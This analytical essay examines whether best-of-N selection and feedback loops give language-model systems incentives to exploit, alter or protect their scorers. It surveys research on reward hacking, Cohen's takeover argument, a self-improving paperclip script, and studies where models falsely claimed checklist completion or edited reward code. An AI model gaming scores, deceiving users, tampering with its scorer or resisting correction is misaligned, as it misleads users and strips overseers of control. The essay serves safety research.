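A second unit test shows that an outer loop isn't always necessary. The learner plays a game against its past self, in which cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should never cooperate. Yet Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is receiving the reward for that, so it overestimates the current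 reward from cooperating. The failures required particular starting conditions, and without them the learner always stopped cooperating.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed its readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Copying the better performers' weights among 20 recommenders every ten steps made them accurate sooner and shifted the readership faster. The outer loop didn't select settings in this experiment, so copying alone was enough to produce these effects. Because the researchers built the shifting readership into the simulation, the result concerns how training methods behave when a recommender can change its readership, not how often real recommenders can.

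### Copying weights and copying nothing

Population-based training and best-of-N both compare several alternatives by their results and keep the best, whether or not any alternative contains a plan. But population-based training copies the winner's weights into other learners, which then behave as the winner did, and the next comparison starts from them. Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged, so selecting a patch that rewrites the tests doesn't make the model more likely to write another.

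The two procedures also differ in who benefits from a side effect. In the unit tests, each learner had its own copy of the environment, so a learner that made its own task easier gained an advantage over its rivals. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through the copies, so the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next and the one that produced it gains no advantage over the others. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. However, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time with only ten learners and comparisons at every step. The remedy also didn't work in the recommender simulation.

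Best-of-N with a shared test suite resembles context swapping, though nobody designed it for that purpose. If today's winning patch makes the tests easier, all eight of tomorrow's candidates face the same easier tests, and a candidate gains no advantage over the others by resembling today's winner. Krueger and colleagues didn't test best-of-N, so this is an inference from how the two procedures work. The inference would not apply to a program search that gave each family of programs its own lasting workspace, because a program that weakened the tests in its workspace would pass the advantage to its own descendants, much as in population-based training.

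### The thermostat and its designers

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test for whether a system is an agent. Under this test, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their opening example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped three times out of four, going right would succeed only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knew about the change would go left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks water as well as any agent could, but unlike the mouse, it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

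The test also requires that the system be able to learn of the change, for example because the change lasts over many trials. The adaptation must also depend on the action's effects, so it should stop if the action no longer affects anything.

A thermostat does not count as an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat together with the process that created it does, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The trained policy "in general, won't be an agent", because it no longer adapts.

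Replying to a comment on *Discovering agents*, a post announcing the paper, one of its authors extends the point to a spinal reflex. Humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in another environment, so on this view evolution, not the reflex, does the adapting. The author contrasts such cases with "proper agents", which adapt by themselves rather than just inheriting their agency from whatever made them.

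A frozen language model's training matters in practice, because the model's habits may be well adapted to the scorer its developers used then, even if it never responds to the scorer that now selects among its outputs.

### Three changes to the calendar system

Kenton and colleagues' examples do not include best-of-N. The table's entries come from reasoning about how their test applies to the calendar system, not from experiments.

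| Change | The model's proposals | The selected patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the scorer without telling the model | Stay the same | Changes |
| Change what a patch would do to later scoring, when the scorer reads only the text | Stay the same | Stays the same |
| Describe either change in the prompt | May change | May change |

Suppose the system now gives the highest score to the patch that passes the fewest tests. The model receives the same prompt and writes the same kinds of patches with the same probabilities, but the selector now chooses among the three patches that don't compile instead of the two that passed all twenty tests. Reversing the scorer can also greatly change how often a rare output is selected. With ten candidates, an exploit that the model writes once in 1,000 answers is selected about 1% of the time if it ranks above everything else. If the reversal puts it below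 everything else, it is selected only when all ten candidates contain it, or once in 10^30 requests.

The frozen model therefore fails the test here, but the combined system passes because best-of-N tries several outputs and keeps the one that does best under the current scorer. An ordinary thermostat fails because it follows a rule that suited the old heater. If it instead tested eight settings each evening and kept the one that brought the room closest to the right temperature, it would also cope with a rewired heater.

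This makes the test easy to pass, and a system can pass it without memory or foresight. Best-of-N adapts at the next request, but it can make an answer at most N times as likely, so it can't make a very rare answer common. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, with speed and effectiveness as separate measures. The combined system would adapt quickly but often ineffectively.

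In an experiment from *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026), adaptation also happened outside a frozen model. With only a prompt, a frozen Qwen model scored 0.16 out of 1 at identifying which parts of an environment its actions directly affected. It scored 0.68 when separate software checked the evidence after each action and updated a memory. A planner without the language model also scored 0.68, so the software accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Unlike plain best-of-N, the software kept a memory from one action to the next.

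Suppose a reward model scores patches by reading them without running them, and one patch edits the project's test file. In one version of the project, an automatic job restores the original file every night, so the edit has no lasting effect. In the other version, the edit stays and makes every later patch pass. A forward-looking agent would have very different reasons to prefer the patch in the two versions. But the patch's text is the same in both, so the reward model gives it the same score and the selector makes the same choice.

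By Kenton and colleagues' test, the combined system doesn't select patches in order to influence later scoring, even if a patch it selects does so. That could change with a scorer that predicts consequences, such as a judge model that has information about the nightly job and accounts for the lasting effect. Its scores could differ between the two versions, and the system could then select a different patch.

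Running patches before scoring them makes the system sensitive to some effects on the scorer, but only those that occur before the patch is scored. A patch that overwrites the test file gets a perfect score if the file is writable during the run and fails if it is read-only. The selected patch can therefore depend on whether candidates can alter the tests, but not on how the alteration would affect future scores.

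**Describing the change to the model.** A frozen model's weights determine how it responds to each prompt, and an operator can use the prompt to tell the model about a change. The model may write more patches that special-case three leap days if the prompt says the tests cover only those days, and more thorough patches if the prompt mentions a hundred random dates. A thermostat has no input through which someone could tell it about the rewired heater.

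MacDermott and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, note that language models "can be taught some things in the prompt". They place such models in the highest of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's four classes of agent, those that learn from others. Roman Leventov objects in the comments on *Discovering Agents* that its framework treats policies as nearly fixed within a single interaction, even though a system capable of reflection can switch policy in response to one event.

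*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) allows for this mathematically by considering policies that take a description of the change as an input. Such a policy can be a fixed function and still choose different actions as the consequences change. Whether a frozen model passes the test then depends on whether the modeller treats the policy as the mapping from prompts to answers, which stays fixed, or as the way the model fixes calendar bugs, which changes. Kenton and colleagues' verdict holds firmly for frozen policies that aren't told about the change, including the model in plain best-of-N unless the prompt describes the scorer.

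The same paper also shows that full adaptation would be a demanding standard. If a policy stays close to optimal under every local change to its environment, an observer could reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the policy alone. A language model that responds sensibly to one described change has met a much weaker standard.

Text in the prompt can redirect a model's choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted part of the reasoning from one decision into the prompt for another. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action that matched the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much was inserted, and gave the action from the original decision 13% to 17%. But the inserted reasoning already pointed toward an action, so the experiment did not test whether the model would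 work out for itself how to respond to a description of new consequences.

A direct test could compare three prompts for the calendar task:

1. The tests check three leap days, and the system will return the patch that passes the most tests.
2. The tests check a hundred random dates, and the system will return the patch that passes the most tests.
3. The tests check three leap days, but the system will ignore the results and return a patch at random.

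If special-casing became common only under the first prompt, the model would be responding to how its output affects selection. If it became equally common under the third, the mention of three leap days might have suggested the idea. Even a clear result would not show why the model behaved this way, because a model that treats the prompt as a hint about what the developer wants could produce the same pattern as one that learned in training to seek high scores.

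### Incentives on a diagram

A third notion describes which parts of the world an agent could use to get what it wants. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) works with causal influence diagrams, which show a decision, the agent's utility and other variables, with arrows for causal influence. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some different decision would change its expected utility by acting through X alone. For a diagram with one decision, this is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the utility:

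decision → … → X → … → utility

The path has to run from the decision to X and from X to the utility. A change to X that doesn't affect the utility is a side effect, and the agent can't use X if its decision can't affect it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that an earlier definition didn't require the decision to affect X, so it gave a chess program an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if the program had no way to bring it about. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes the narrower notion as covering what an agent is "both able and willing to control".

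The definition applies to the calendar system once a modeller treats the choice of patch as the decision and the patch's score as the utility. If the patch runs before it is scored and the test file is writable, the diagram has a path from the patch through the file to the score, which allows an instrumental control incentive on the file. If the reward model only reads the patch, any edit to the file happens after scoring and is a side effect.

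A system can have an instrumental control incentive on the scorer without having an incentive to corrupt it. For example, a patch that accidentally damaged the test file would fail, so even an honest system has an incentive to leave the file intact.

### Does the incentive belong to the system or the diagram?

One objection is that such an incentive is a feature of the modeller's diagram rather than a motive in the software. In the read-only case, the modeller can make the incentive appear without changing the software, by relabelling the utility as the sum of all future scores instead of the current one. The patch affects the test file, which affects later scores, and those scores now count towards the utility.

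Researchers who use these diagrams acknowledge that much depends on such choices. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* considers people who inspect a network's internals to see whether it plans to deceive them. It finds an incentive to influence their interpretation, but only "assuming we label the network internals as a decision". Kenton and colleagues write that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility depends on which other variables the model includes.

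They give an example in which one diagram supports opposite conclusions. *Agent Incentives* analyses a recommender that earns utility from the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and finds no incentive to change those opinions. But developers commonly build a click predictor from past data on how users reacted to recommendations. If the recommendations had changed users' opinions differently, the predictor would have been different, and so would the recommender's policy. By the counterfactual test, that recommender is influencing its users in a goal-directed way. The original diagram doesn't show this because it has no arrow for how the predictor was built.

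Reward models raise the same difficulty because developers train them on human judgements. If people became easier to flatter and developers retrained the reward model on the new ratings, selection would favour flattery more. A diagram of a single request that shows the reward model as fixed would leave out this effect.

Whether an incentive shows up also depends on how finely the system is divided. In actor-critic learning, an actor chooses the actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. The critic's utility depends on the accuracy of its prediction, and no path from its prediction to that utility runs through the state of the world, so the diagram implies that nothing is trying to influence the state. They consider this wrong, because the actor and critic together do steer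 the world toward reward. A coarser diagram that treats the pair as one agent shows the incentive. Best-of-N is similarly divided into a scorer that only gives ratings and a selector that only follows them, so examining each part separately could miss an incentive that belongs to the combined system.

A diagram can't establish a motive, but experiments can show that some diagrams are wrong. If the scorer reads only the text of a patch, changing the patch's later effects doesn't change the selector's choice, so a diagram with the sum of future scores as this system's utility is wrong. Reversing the scorer does change the choice, which supports a diagram with the current score as the utility.

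In the comments on *Discovering agents*, Leventov argues that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism or observe it separately from its effects, it exists only in the modeller's imagination. This objection barely weakens claims about the combined system, because an engineer can quickly replace the scorer and compare the outputs. It more seriously weakens the claim that the frozen model itself has the goal of getting a high score. An engineer can't change that supposed goal as easily as swapping a reward model, so the evidence has to come indirectly, from how the model's answers vary with the information in its prompt.

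## Whether selection gives a reason to protect or seize the scorer

A patch that special-cases three leap days gets one high score on one request. The larger worry is that a system would take lasting control of whatever produces its score and then stop anyone from correcting it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would do this. They had in mind agents that learn and plan over long periods. Some of their premises fail for a frozen model whose outputs a selector picks, most importantly the premise that the agent plans for reward over time.

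### Six premises

*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022) restates the argument as six assumptions about an agent that plans over the long term and has to learn how its environment works.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would. One hypothesis is that reward comes from doing the task, such as winning at chess. Another is that reward comes from the equipment that delivers it, such as the memory cell that records whether the agent has won.
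2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of finding out which hypothesis is right, and acts accordingly.
3. The agent doesn't start with a strong bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. The agent can test the two hypotheses against each other at little cost.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as gaining control of the equipment, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
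6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it can win, including one with people over resources and infrastructure.

An agent that meets these conditions would learn that controlling the equipment brings reward whether or not it does the task. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes how such an agent could give itself maximal reward from then on if it took over the world and neutralized every intelligent threat, including people. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the paper's conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

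Cohen personally estimates at most a 10% chance that at least one assumption would fail in every dangerously advanced agent built by developers who weren't trying to avoid the problem. He says he has biased this estimate toward optimism.

The table applies the premises to plain best-of-N.

| Premise | Does it hold in plain best-of-N? |
|---|---|
| Planning for reward over time | No, the selector compares only current scores |
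| 1. Hypotheses about reward | The model may form them, but the selector doesn't |
| 2. Rational decisions about learning | No, because nothing learned carries over to the next request |
| 3. No strong bias toward the intended goal | Not needed, since the selector follows the score whatever produced it |
| 4. Cheap tests | No, the model never sees the result |
| 5. Enough possible actions | Depends on what candidates can do before and after scoring |
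| 6. Ability to beat opponents | Depends on the model's abilities, not on whether its weights change |

A language model could easily meet the first premise. Cohen thinks an agent that had only seen chessboards would probably favour the simple hypothesis that reward comes from winning. But he expects developers to build advanced agents on pre-trained models of the real world, which would make the equipment easier to represent. Language models are trained on text about reward models and test suites, so a frozen model may be able to describe its scorer quite accurately.

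An agent can know where reward comes from without wanting it. A commenter on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* gives the example of a monk who can work out that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation. On this view, the disagreement is over which goals drive the agent.

Cohen replies to such objections that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must learn from the early rounds what raises the score. He argues that an agent with this strategy would consider it elsewhere too, and find that it works there. In plain best-of-N, however, the model is never shown a score it could use in this way.

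Cohen names two conditions that undermine the fourth premise. If an agent cares only about a short period, an experiment uses up much of the time in which it could use the knowledge. If it has stopped learning, experiments are useless to it. He expects few developers to give up long-term planning or continual learning without a good reason. Plain best-of-N lacks both by default, although an operator can restore either one by adding memory or selecting over a longer period.

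The first four premises explain how an agent would come to aim at controlling its reward equipment. A selector doesn't have to learn to favor high scores, because its rule is to choose the output with the highest score. However, that rule doesn't take later scores into account.

### One thousand requests

Suppose a system will answer 1,000 requests with the same scorer. On the first request, the selector has two candidates. Candidate A scores 0.9, and similar answers will score 0.9 on every later request. Candidate B scores 0.8, but using it will change the scorer so that every later answer gets 1.0.

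Plain best-of-N picks A, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. An agent that adds up its scores compares the totals:

A: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

B: 0.8 + 999 × 1.0 = 999.8

It prefers B by a wide margin. The horizon, meaning the number of requests whose scores count, doesn't have to be long for this. Let c be what B loses on the first request and g what it gains on each later one. Over H requests, B has the higher total if

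(H − 1) × g > c

In the example, c and g are both 0.1, so the two candidates tie over two requests and B has the higher total over three. If B raised each later score by only 0.001, it would need at least 102 requests to have the higher total.

Many agents in reinforcement learning discount the future instead of stopping at a fixed point. They multiply the next score by a factor γ between 0 and 1, the one after by γ², and so on. With no final request, B is then better if

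g × γ / (1 − γ) > c

With the original numbers, B is better for any γ above 0.5. With a gain of 0.001 per request, B is better only if γ exceeds about 0.99. Discounting therefore protects the scorer only if the agent is very short-sighted or gains little from controlling the scorer.

Selection can have a long horizon even if the model doesn't plan. Suppose the system runs the frozen model through all 1,000 requests several times, in separate copies of the environment, and keeps the run with the highest total score. A run that uses B early enough then beats one that always uses A. Even if B first appears at request 998, the run scores 900.1 against 900. If one run in 100 includes B early enough, and no other strategy scores higher, the best of twenty runs includes B about 18% of the time, even if the model only ever writes B by accident.

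The operator could prevent this result by regrading the finished runs with a saved copy of the original scorer. If the later answers still score 0.9 each, a run that uses B on the first request totals 899.9 and narrowly loses. But regrading, like current-RF optimization, leaves a motive to corrupt the scorer's inputs. Cohen expects a capable agent to build other agents for that purpose. In the example, a candidate that arranged for false data to reach the original scorer on the next 999 requests would keep its advantage after regrading.

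### What sets the horizon

Selection can have a long horizon even when it chooses one answer at a time, because a score can include a prediction of later results. If a scorer estimates the total of all future scores, it rates A at 900 and B at 999.8, so the selector picks B on the first request. A prefix scorer that predicts the grade of a finished answer has a horizon that ends with that answer, but a judge model asked which patch will lead to the best test results over the coming year has a much longer one. If the judge treats results from altered tests as real, it may favour a patch that alters the tests.

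People can also lengthen the horizon from outside. Suppose a company tries twenty versions of its instructions to the model, gives each version its own copy of the system, and compares average scores after 1,000 requests. One version happens to make the model write B on the first request. That version averages 0.9998 and the others average 0.9, so the company adopts it. The company never changes the weights or shows the model a score. This resembles the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, except that it copies instructions instead of weights.

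The same reasoning applies to protecting a scorer. Suppose the scorer overrates long answers and its operator plans to correct it tomorrow. An answer that persuades the operator not to would keep future scores high, which an agent that adds up scores across requests would count as a benefit. Plain best-of-N ignores future scores, so it would choose that answer only if it scored highest on the current request.

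If B did change the scorer, plain best-of-N wouldn't favour keeping the change either. Every later candidate would score 1.0, so the selector would choose at random, and an answer that defended the altered scorer would have no advantage over one that reported it. A score-summing agent, however, would expect to lose 0.1 per request if the operator restored the original scorer, so it would have a reason to resist.

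But the scorer can be altered without any incentive. Suppose A and B both appear on every request, both score 0.9 on the current request each time, and the selector breaks ties at random. The selector then has a 99.9% chance of picking B at least once in the first ten requests. Once it does, the altered scorer stays in place unless somebody notices. Short-horizon selection removes the reward for future control, but it doesn't penalize an answer that gains control as a side effect.

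### Siren worlds

Another argument does not depend on an agent. In a thought experiment about "siren worlds", people inspect possible futures and bring about the one that looks best. Suppose at first that a malicious AI designs these futures. It could fill the parts people inspect with whatever they find most moving, and hide terrible suffering in details they never examine.

The example doesn't need a malicious AI designer, though one makes it easier to imagine. A search through all possible futures will also find the deceptive one, and the inspectors will choose it if it looks better than every honest alternative.

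A future can win under inspection for the wrong reasons even if it hides no suffering. People in a good future would mostly get on with their lives without constantly proving to an imagined observer that they are happy. A future populated by puppets that constantly display happiness could therefore do better under inspection. Adding more checks changes which future wins, but the winner is still the one that best passes the checks.

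The result depends on how much of the space the search covers. A sample of a thousand random futures would be very unlikely to include a siren world, but it would also be unlikely to include a good future, which might take a trillion samples to find. Best-of-N has a similar trade-off, but a language model is already more likely to produce sensible answers, so ten attempts can include a useful one. Selection can make a rare deceptive answer at most N times as probable.

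Stopping at the first acceptable option also helps. Suppose one future in 100 looks acceptable and one in a billion is a siren world that would pass any inspection. Taking the first acceptable future returns a siren world once in ten million searches, while searching all the futures for the most attractive one returns one every time.

A third way to limit the search is to consider only futures that follow from a few important decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give about 33.6 million combinations, few enough that a siren world is unlikely to be among them by chance. But this fails if one of the choices is to switch on an AI that is trying to please the inspectors, because choosing it could lead to a future designed to pass inspection.

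A siren world misleads its inspectors, who play the role of the scorer, through what they look at. It may remove them once people create it, but that wouldn't help it get selected, because the inspectors grade it only once, before it exists. The thought experiment gives good reason to expect hard selection to favour misleading outputs even if nothing in the system has a motive, but no separate reason to expect selection for lasting control of the scorer.

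### A script for paperclips

A single answer can keep having effects long after the selector has finished. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a very capable language model that has no wants of its own, keeps no memory between runs, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought in each run. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

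The user in the story reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might crash, or it might place many orders. In the worst case, the output of one call to the model points out that the calls aren't coordinated and includes a new version of the program that coordinates them. Another call adds a shared database of results. The best-coordinated branch of the program shuts the others down and continues to improve itself. The underlying model is no smarter than before, and each call has only answered its prompt.

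Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from optimality, the ability to find answers that work extremely well. Programs that act as agents are dangerous because they are among the answers that work. A scorer that graded plans by the number of paperclips they would produce might rank the program above the shops, and best-of-N would then make the program more likely to reach the user.

The program can have a longer horizon than the frozen model because it can keep a database, run for days and compare results over time. If its target were a score it could influence, the argument about 1,000 requests would apply to the running program, but not to the selector that chose it. Cohen makes a related point that switching off an agent could come too late, because the agent could already have launched a helper that goes on securing the reward.

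The story isn't evidence that present models would do this, and each step depends on the previous one working. The program as written calls the model through a command whose name the model guessed. Somebody also has to run the program with shell access, which a system that only shows text to its users doesn't provide.

Critics also reject the title's suggestion that optimization and agency are independent, which they consider false under any reasonable definition of the two terms. Finding a plan that will work in an unfamiliar situation requires predicting consequences and choosing steps that lead to the goal, and that is much of what people mean by agency. Veedrac accepts part of this and describes even the first version of the program as an agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. Veedrac also says the model's choice to write the program involved some thought about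 consequences.

Best-of-N shows that weak optimization doesn't need an agent, because a selector could pick the best of 1,000 random numbers. But choosing one candidate out of 1,000 contributes only about ten bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Finding one particular 300-character program among random strings of that length would take nearly 2,000 bits. Many different programs would work, so the true requirement is smaller, but the model still has to supply almost all of it. The selector's lack of goals is therefore less reassuring when the result depends more on the model's own ability to find plans.

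### Being graded and wanting a high grade

A frozen model can produce answers that get high grades without having high grades as a goal. Alignment researchers use the term "grader-optimizer" for an agent that does have this goal.

In one parable about the difference, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. The boy comes to value hard work in one version, and plans that his mother would rate highly in the other. The two boys behave alike while they are young. As the second boy gets cleverer, he notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that keeps her son near the gym, so he starts to spend his time there. Eventually he looks for whatever strange words or gestures would make her give the highest rating. The first boy may sometimes be wrong about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for such mistakes.

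Critics of grader-optimizers argue that this design sets two parts of a system against each other, because the agent searches for errors in the grader and the grader must withstand that search. They doubt that anyone can build a grader that stays accurate on every plan a very capable agent might find. They object similarly to choosing the highest-rated of all possible plans, where the winner's curse is strongest.

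These critics don't object to grading as such. Someone who thinks of three research projects, rates them by instinct and picks the best isn't a grader-optimizer, because the ratings are only a means of finding a good project. A grader-optimizer and an ordinary planner would differ if offered the plan that their instincts would rate highest out of all conceivable plans. The grader-optimizer would want it, but the ordinary planner should be suspicious, because such an extreme rating probably results from a flaw in their judgement.

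By this standard, the model in plain best-of-N doesn't have to be a grader-optimizer. The selector always takes the output with the highest score and can't check whether that score is misleading, so the operator has to limit the selection pressure, for example by keeping N small.

The case against grader-optimizers also doesn't depend on the agent being able to reach the grader physically. A grader that only evaluates plans can still give a terrible plan a high rating. Like the siren worlds argument, this one is about exploiting and misleading a scorer. There is pressure to alter or protect the scorer only if the grade depends on what happens to the scorer.

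Defenders of strong graders reply that the comparison between the two boys is unfair because it assumes that someone succeeded in giving the first boy the right values. If his mother had praised him whenever he looked busy, he might have come to value looking busy. Errors in grading during his upbringing would then cause trouble even though he never tried to please a grader. These defenders also think a grader could examine both the reasoning behind a plan and the finished plan, and become more capable as the agent did. It would only have to be good enough that this particular agent couldn't find its errors.

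The first boy still has one advantage, because he needs accurate grading only while his values are forming, whereas inference-time selection depends on it for as long as the system runs.

The critics also point out that realistic planners consider only a handful of plans, leaving selection little room to find errors. The reply is that a short list is safe only if the model proposing the plans rarely includes exploits. If a model writes a top-scoring exploit in one answer out of 1,000, three candidates include it about 0.3% of the time. If training has led the model to write that exploit in half of its answers, three candidates include it 87.5% of the time, and a single answer with no selection contains it 50% of the time.

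## When scores return to the model's context

In plain best-of-N, the model writes every candidate from the same prompt, so the eighth can't depend on how the first seven scored. In many other systems, the model can use feedback on one attempt when it makes the next. A coding assistant runs its program, reads the failed test and tries again. A writing tool may get criticism from a second model before it revises a draft.

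### A fixed function with a changing input

In plain best-of-N, every candidate for a task q comes from the same distribution, π(y | q). When the system adds earlier attempts and their scores to the prompt, attempt t comes from

π(y | q, y_1, r_1, …, y_(t−1), r_(t−1))

where y_i is an earlier output and r_i is its score. As Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, point out, the model's policy on the task can then change from one attempt to the next although its weights don't. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, though they disagree about how much it resembles the ordinary kind.

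The N-fold limit on best-of-N doesn't apply when scores are fed back to the model, because the prompt changes between attempts, as it does in evolutionary program search. A model might almost never special-case the tests on its first attempt, but do it often after five reports that the same date is failing.

The table separates four cases, using the calendar program.

| What returns to the prompt | What the model might read | How long it can affect outputs |
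|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the original request | Not at all |
| A verbal critique | The patch still fails on 29 February | Until the task ends |
| A numerical score | 18 out of 20 for the last patch | Until the task ends |
| Memory from other tasks | Earlier patches, their scores, or lessons drawn from them | Until someone deletes the record |

A critique often works as a new instruction because it describes what the model should do next. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) contrast this with a numerical score alone, which requires the model to infer from its past attempts what would raise the score.

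### Refining an answer against a critic

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how such loops can lead to in-context reward hacking, in which a model uses feedback in its prompt to increase a proxy measure of what people want, and in doing so causes harm or fails the real task. According to the summary in Gallego's *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), a model in a feedback loop can refine either its outputs or its policy.

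A model refines its outputs when it sees how much engagement its earlier tweets got and writes the next one to get more. It refines its policy when feedback, such as an error message from a software service, changes how it goes about the task. In the calendar example, the model refines its output if it adds a special case after a failed test, and refines its policy if it responds to a "permission denied" message by looking for another way to reach the test file. Policy refinement is more likely to lead a model to alter its scorer, because the model can learn from each obstacle it meets.

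When a model refined tweets to increase engagement from simulated readers, the tweets also became more toxic. This exploited the engagement measure, which did not account for toxicity, without changing the measure itself.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, object that toxicity was a separate objective, whereas reward hacking usually means that a proxy diverges from what it stands for. They tested for that divergence by having a model edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge under different prompts. In each round, the judge graded the draft from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and added comments, and the author revised the essay. Three people graded each draft on the same rubric without seeing the dialogue, and nobody graded two drafts from the same series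 of revisions.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's ratings rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both sets of ratings kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and its human ratings improved in the later rounds.

Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the edits drift toward text that both misjudge. One of their controls counts against the simplest version of this explanation. When the same model graded each draft without the dialogue, its grades stayed close to the human grades. If the essay alone were enough to mislead the model, those grades should have diverged too.

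The inflated ratings therefore seem to depend on what the judge had already read, including its own earlier comments. The gap also lost statistical significance when the author model and the judge could see different numbers of earlier drafts. This is closer to misleading the judge than to exploiting a fixed error, but nothing suggests that the author model meant to mislead. The judge may have raised its marks whenever it received a revised draft. Giving it an unchanged draft labelled as a revision would test this.

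### Trying again after a low score

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed the model its reward after a low-scoring attempt, told it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same context. The sequence of attempts, called a rollout, ended when the reward passed a threshold.

In the main task, a user asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist was done before an expensive experiment began. The model had not done some of the items it was responsible for. An honest report gets a score of −1, and a false claim of completion gets 1.

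In 10,000 independent single attempts, gpt-4o-mini never made the false claim, but with reflection it did so in 2% of 512 rollouts. Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because finding no false claims in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce a false claim only 0.3% of the time. For three stronger models, gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97% with reflection, although the researchers generated only 32 rollouts for each of the o1 models.

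The false claim exploits a scorer that rewards completion without checking it. The person misled is the user.

The hardest task gave the model a copy of its own reward code, which it could edit, and a file meant to detect such edits. Neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini altered the reward in this task through reflection alone. With 512 rollouts for gpt-4o-mini and 128 for gpt-4o, this leaves room for true rates of roughly 0.6% and 2.3%. The o1 models, which gamed the checklist more readily, did not take this test. (Some versions of gpt-4o-mini did alter the reward in rare cases, but only after further training had changed their weights.)

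The design limits what the results can show about deployed systems in two ways. First, each model read in the opening prompt that it was in reinforcement learning and which folder held the training code. A user's request would not normally include this information. Second, a model could earn a high reward only by gaming the scoring, so any process that found better-scoring answers would have found the dishonest ones. In some transcripts, the model also shows more confusion than deceit and tries to finish the missing checklist items after the user has said it is too late.

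### Whether the model uses the number

Song and colleagues removed the written reflection and gave GPT-4.1 only its earlier attempts, their scores and a general instruction. In their first task, the Game of 24, the model must combine four given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The same model, given a different prompt, scored each step of an attempt from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to a solution.

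After 50 attempts per puzzle, the model had found a correct solution for 90% of 100 puzzles. Best-of-N reached 49%, even when the researchers let it select using the true answers. This was ordinary improvement at the task, with no sign that the model exploited, misled or altered its scorer. Performance dropped when the researchers set every reward to zero. Attention heads are components that control which earlier text a model draws on. In 29% of those examined in a separate model, Qwen3-32B, attention to past responses correlated with the scores of those responses.

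In another of their tests, the model tried to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and the score measured how much of the real abstract's wording it matched. The scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while best-of-N soon levelled off. Each attempt's score alone revealed a little of the hidden text. A score on hidden test cases could reveal those cases in the same way. Some models in Peng and colleagues' program searches tried to extract test cases like this but failed.

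Kwon and colleagues doubt that the scores in a model's context contribute much to its improvement. They let a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model build up a record of attempts and rewards on coding and science tasks, then repeated the runs with the rewards reversed, replaced by random values, or left out. The model outperformed independent sampling in every version. Reversed rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the coding tasks, and random or missing rewards did about as well as true ones.

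A second experiment kept the attempts in the prompt fixed and varied only the rewards, across six models. Of 360 model-task pairs, 213 showed no improvement over independent sampling. Another 133 improved, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well as true ones. True rewards did best in only 14. Ties counted against true rewards, so the 14 may understate their effect.

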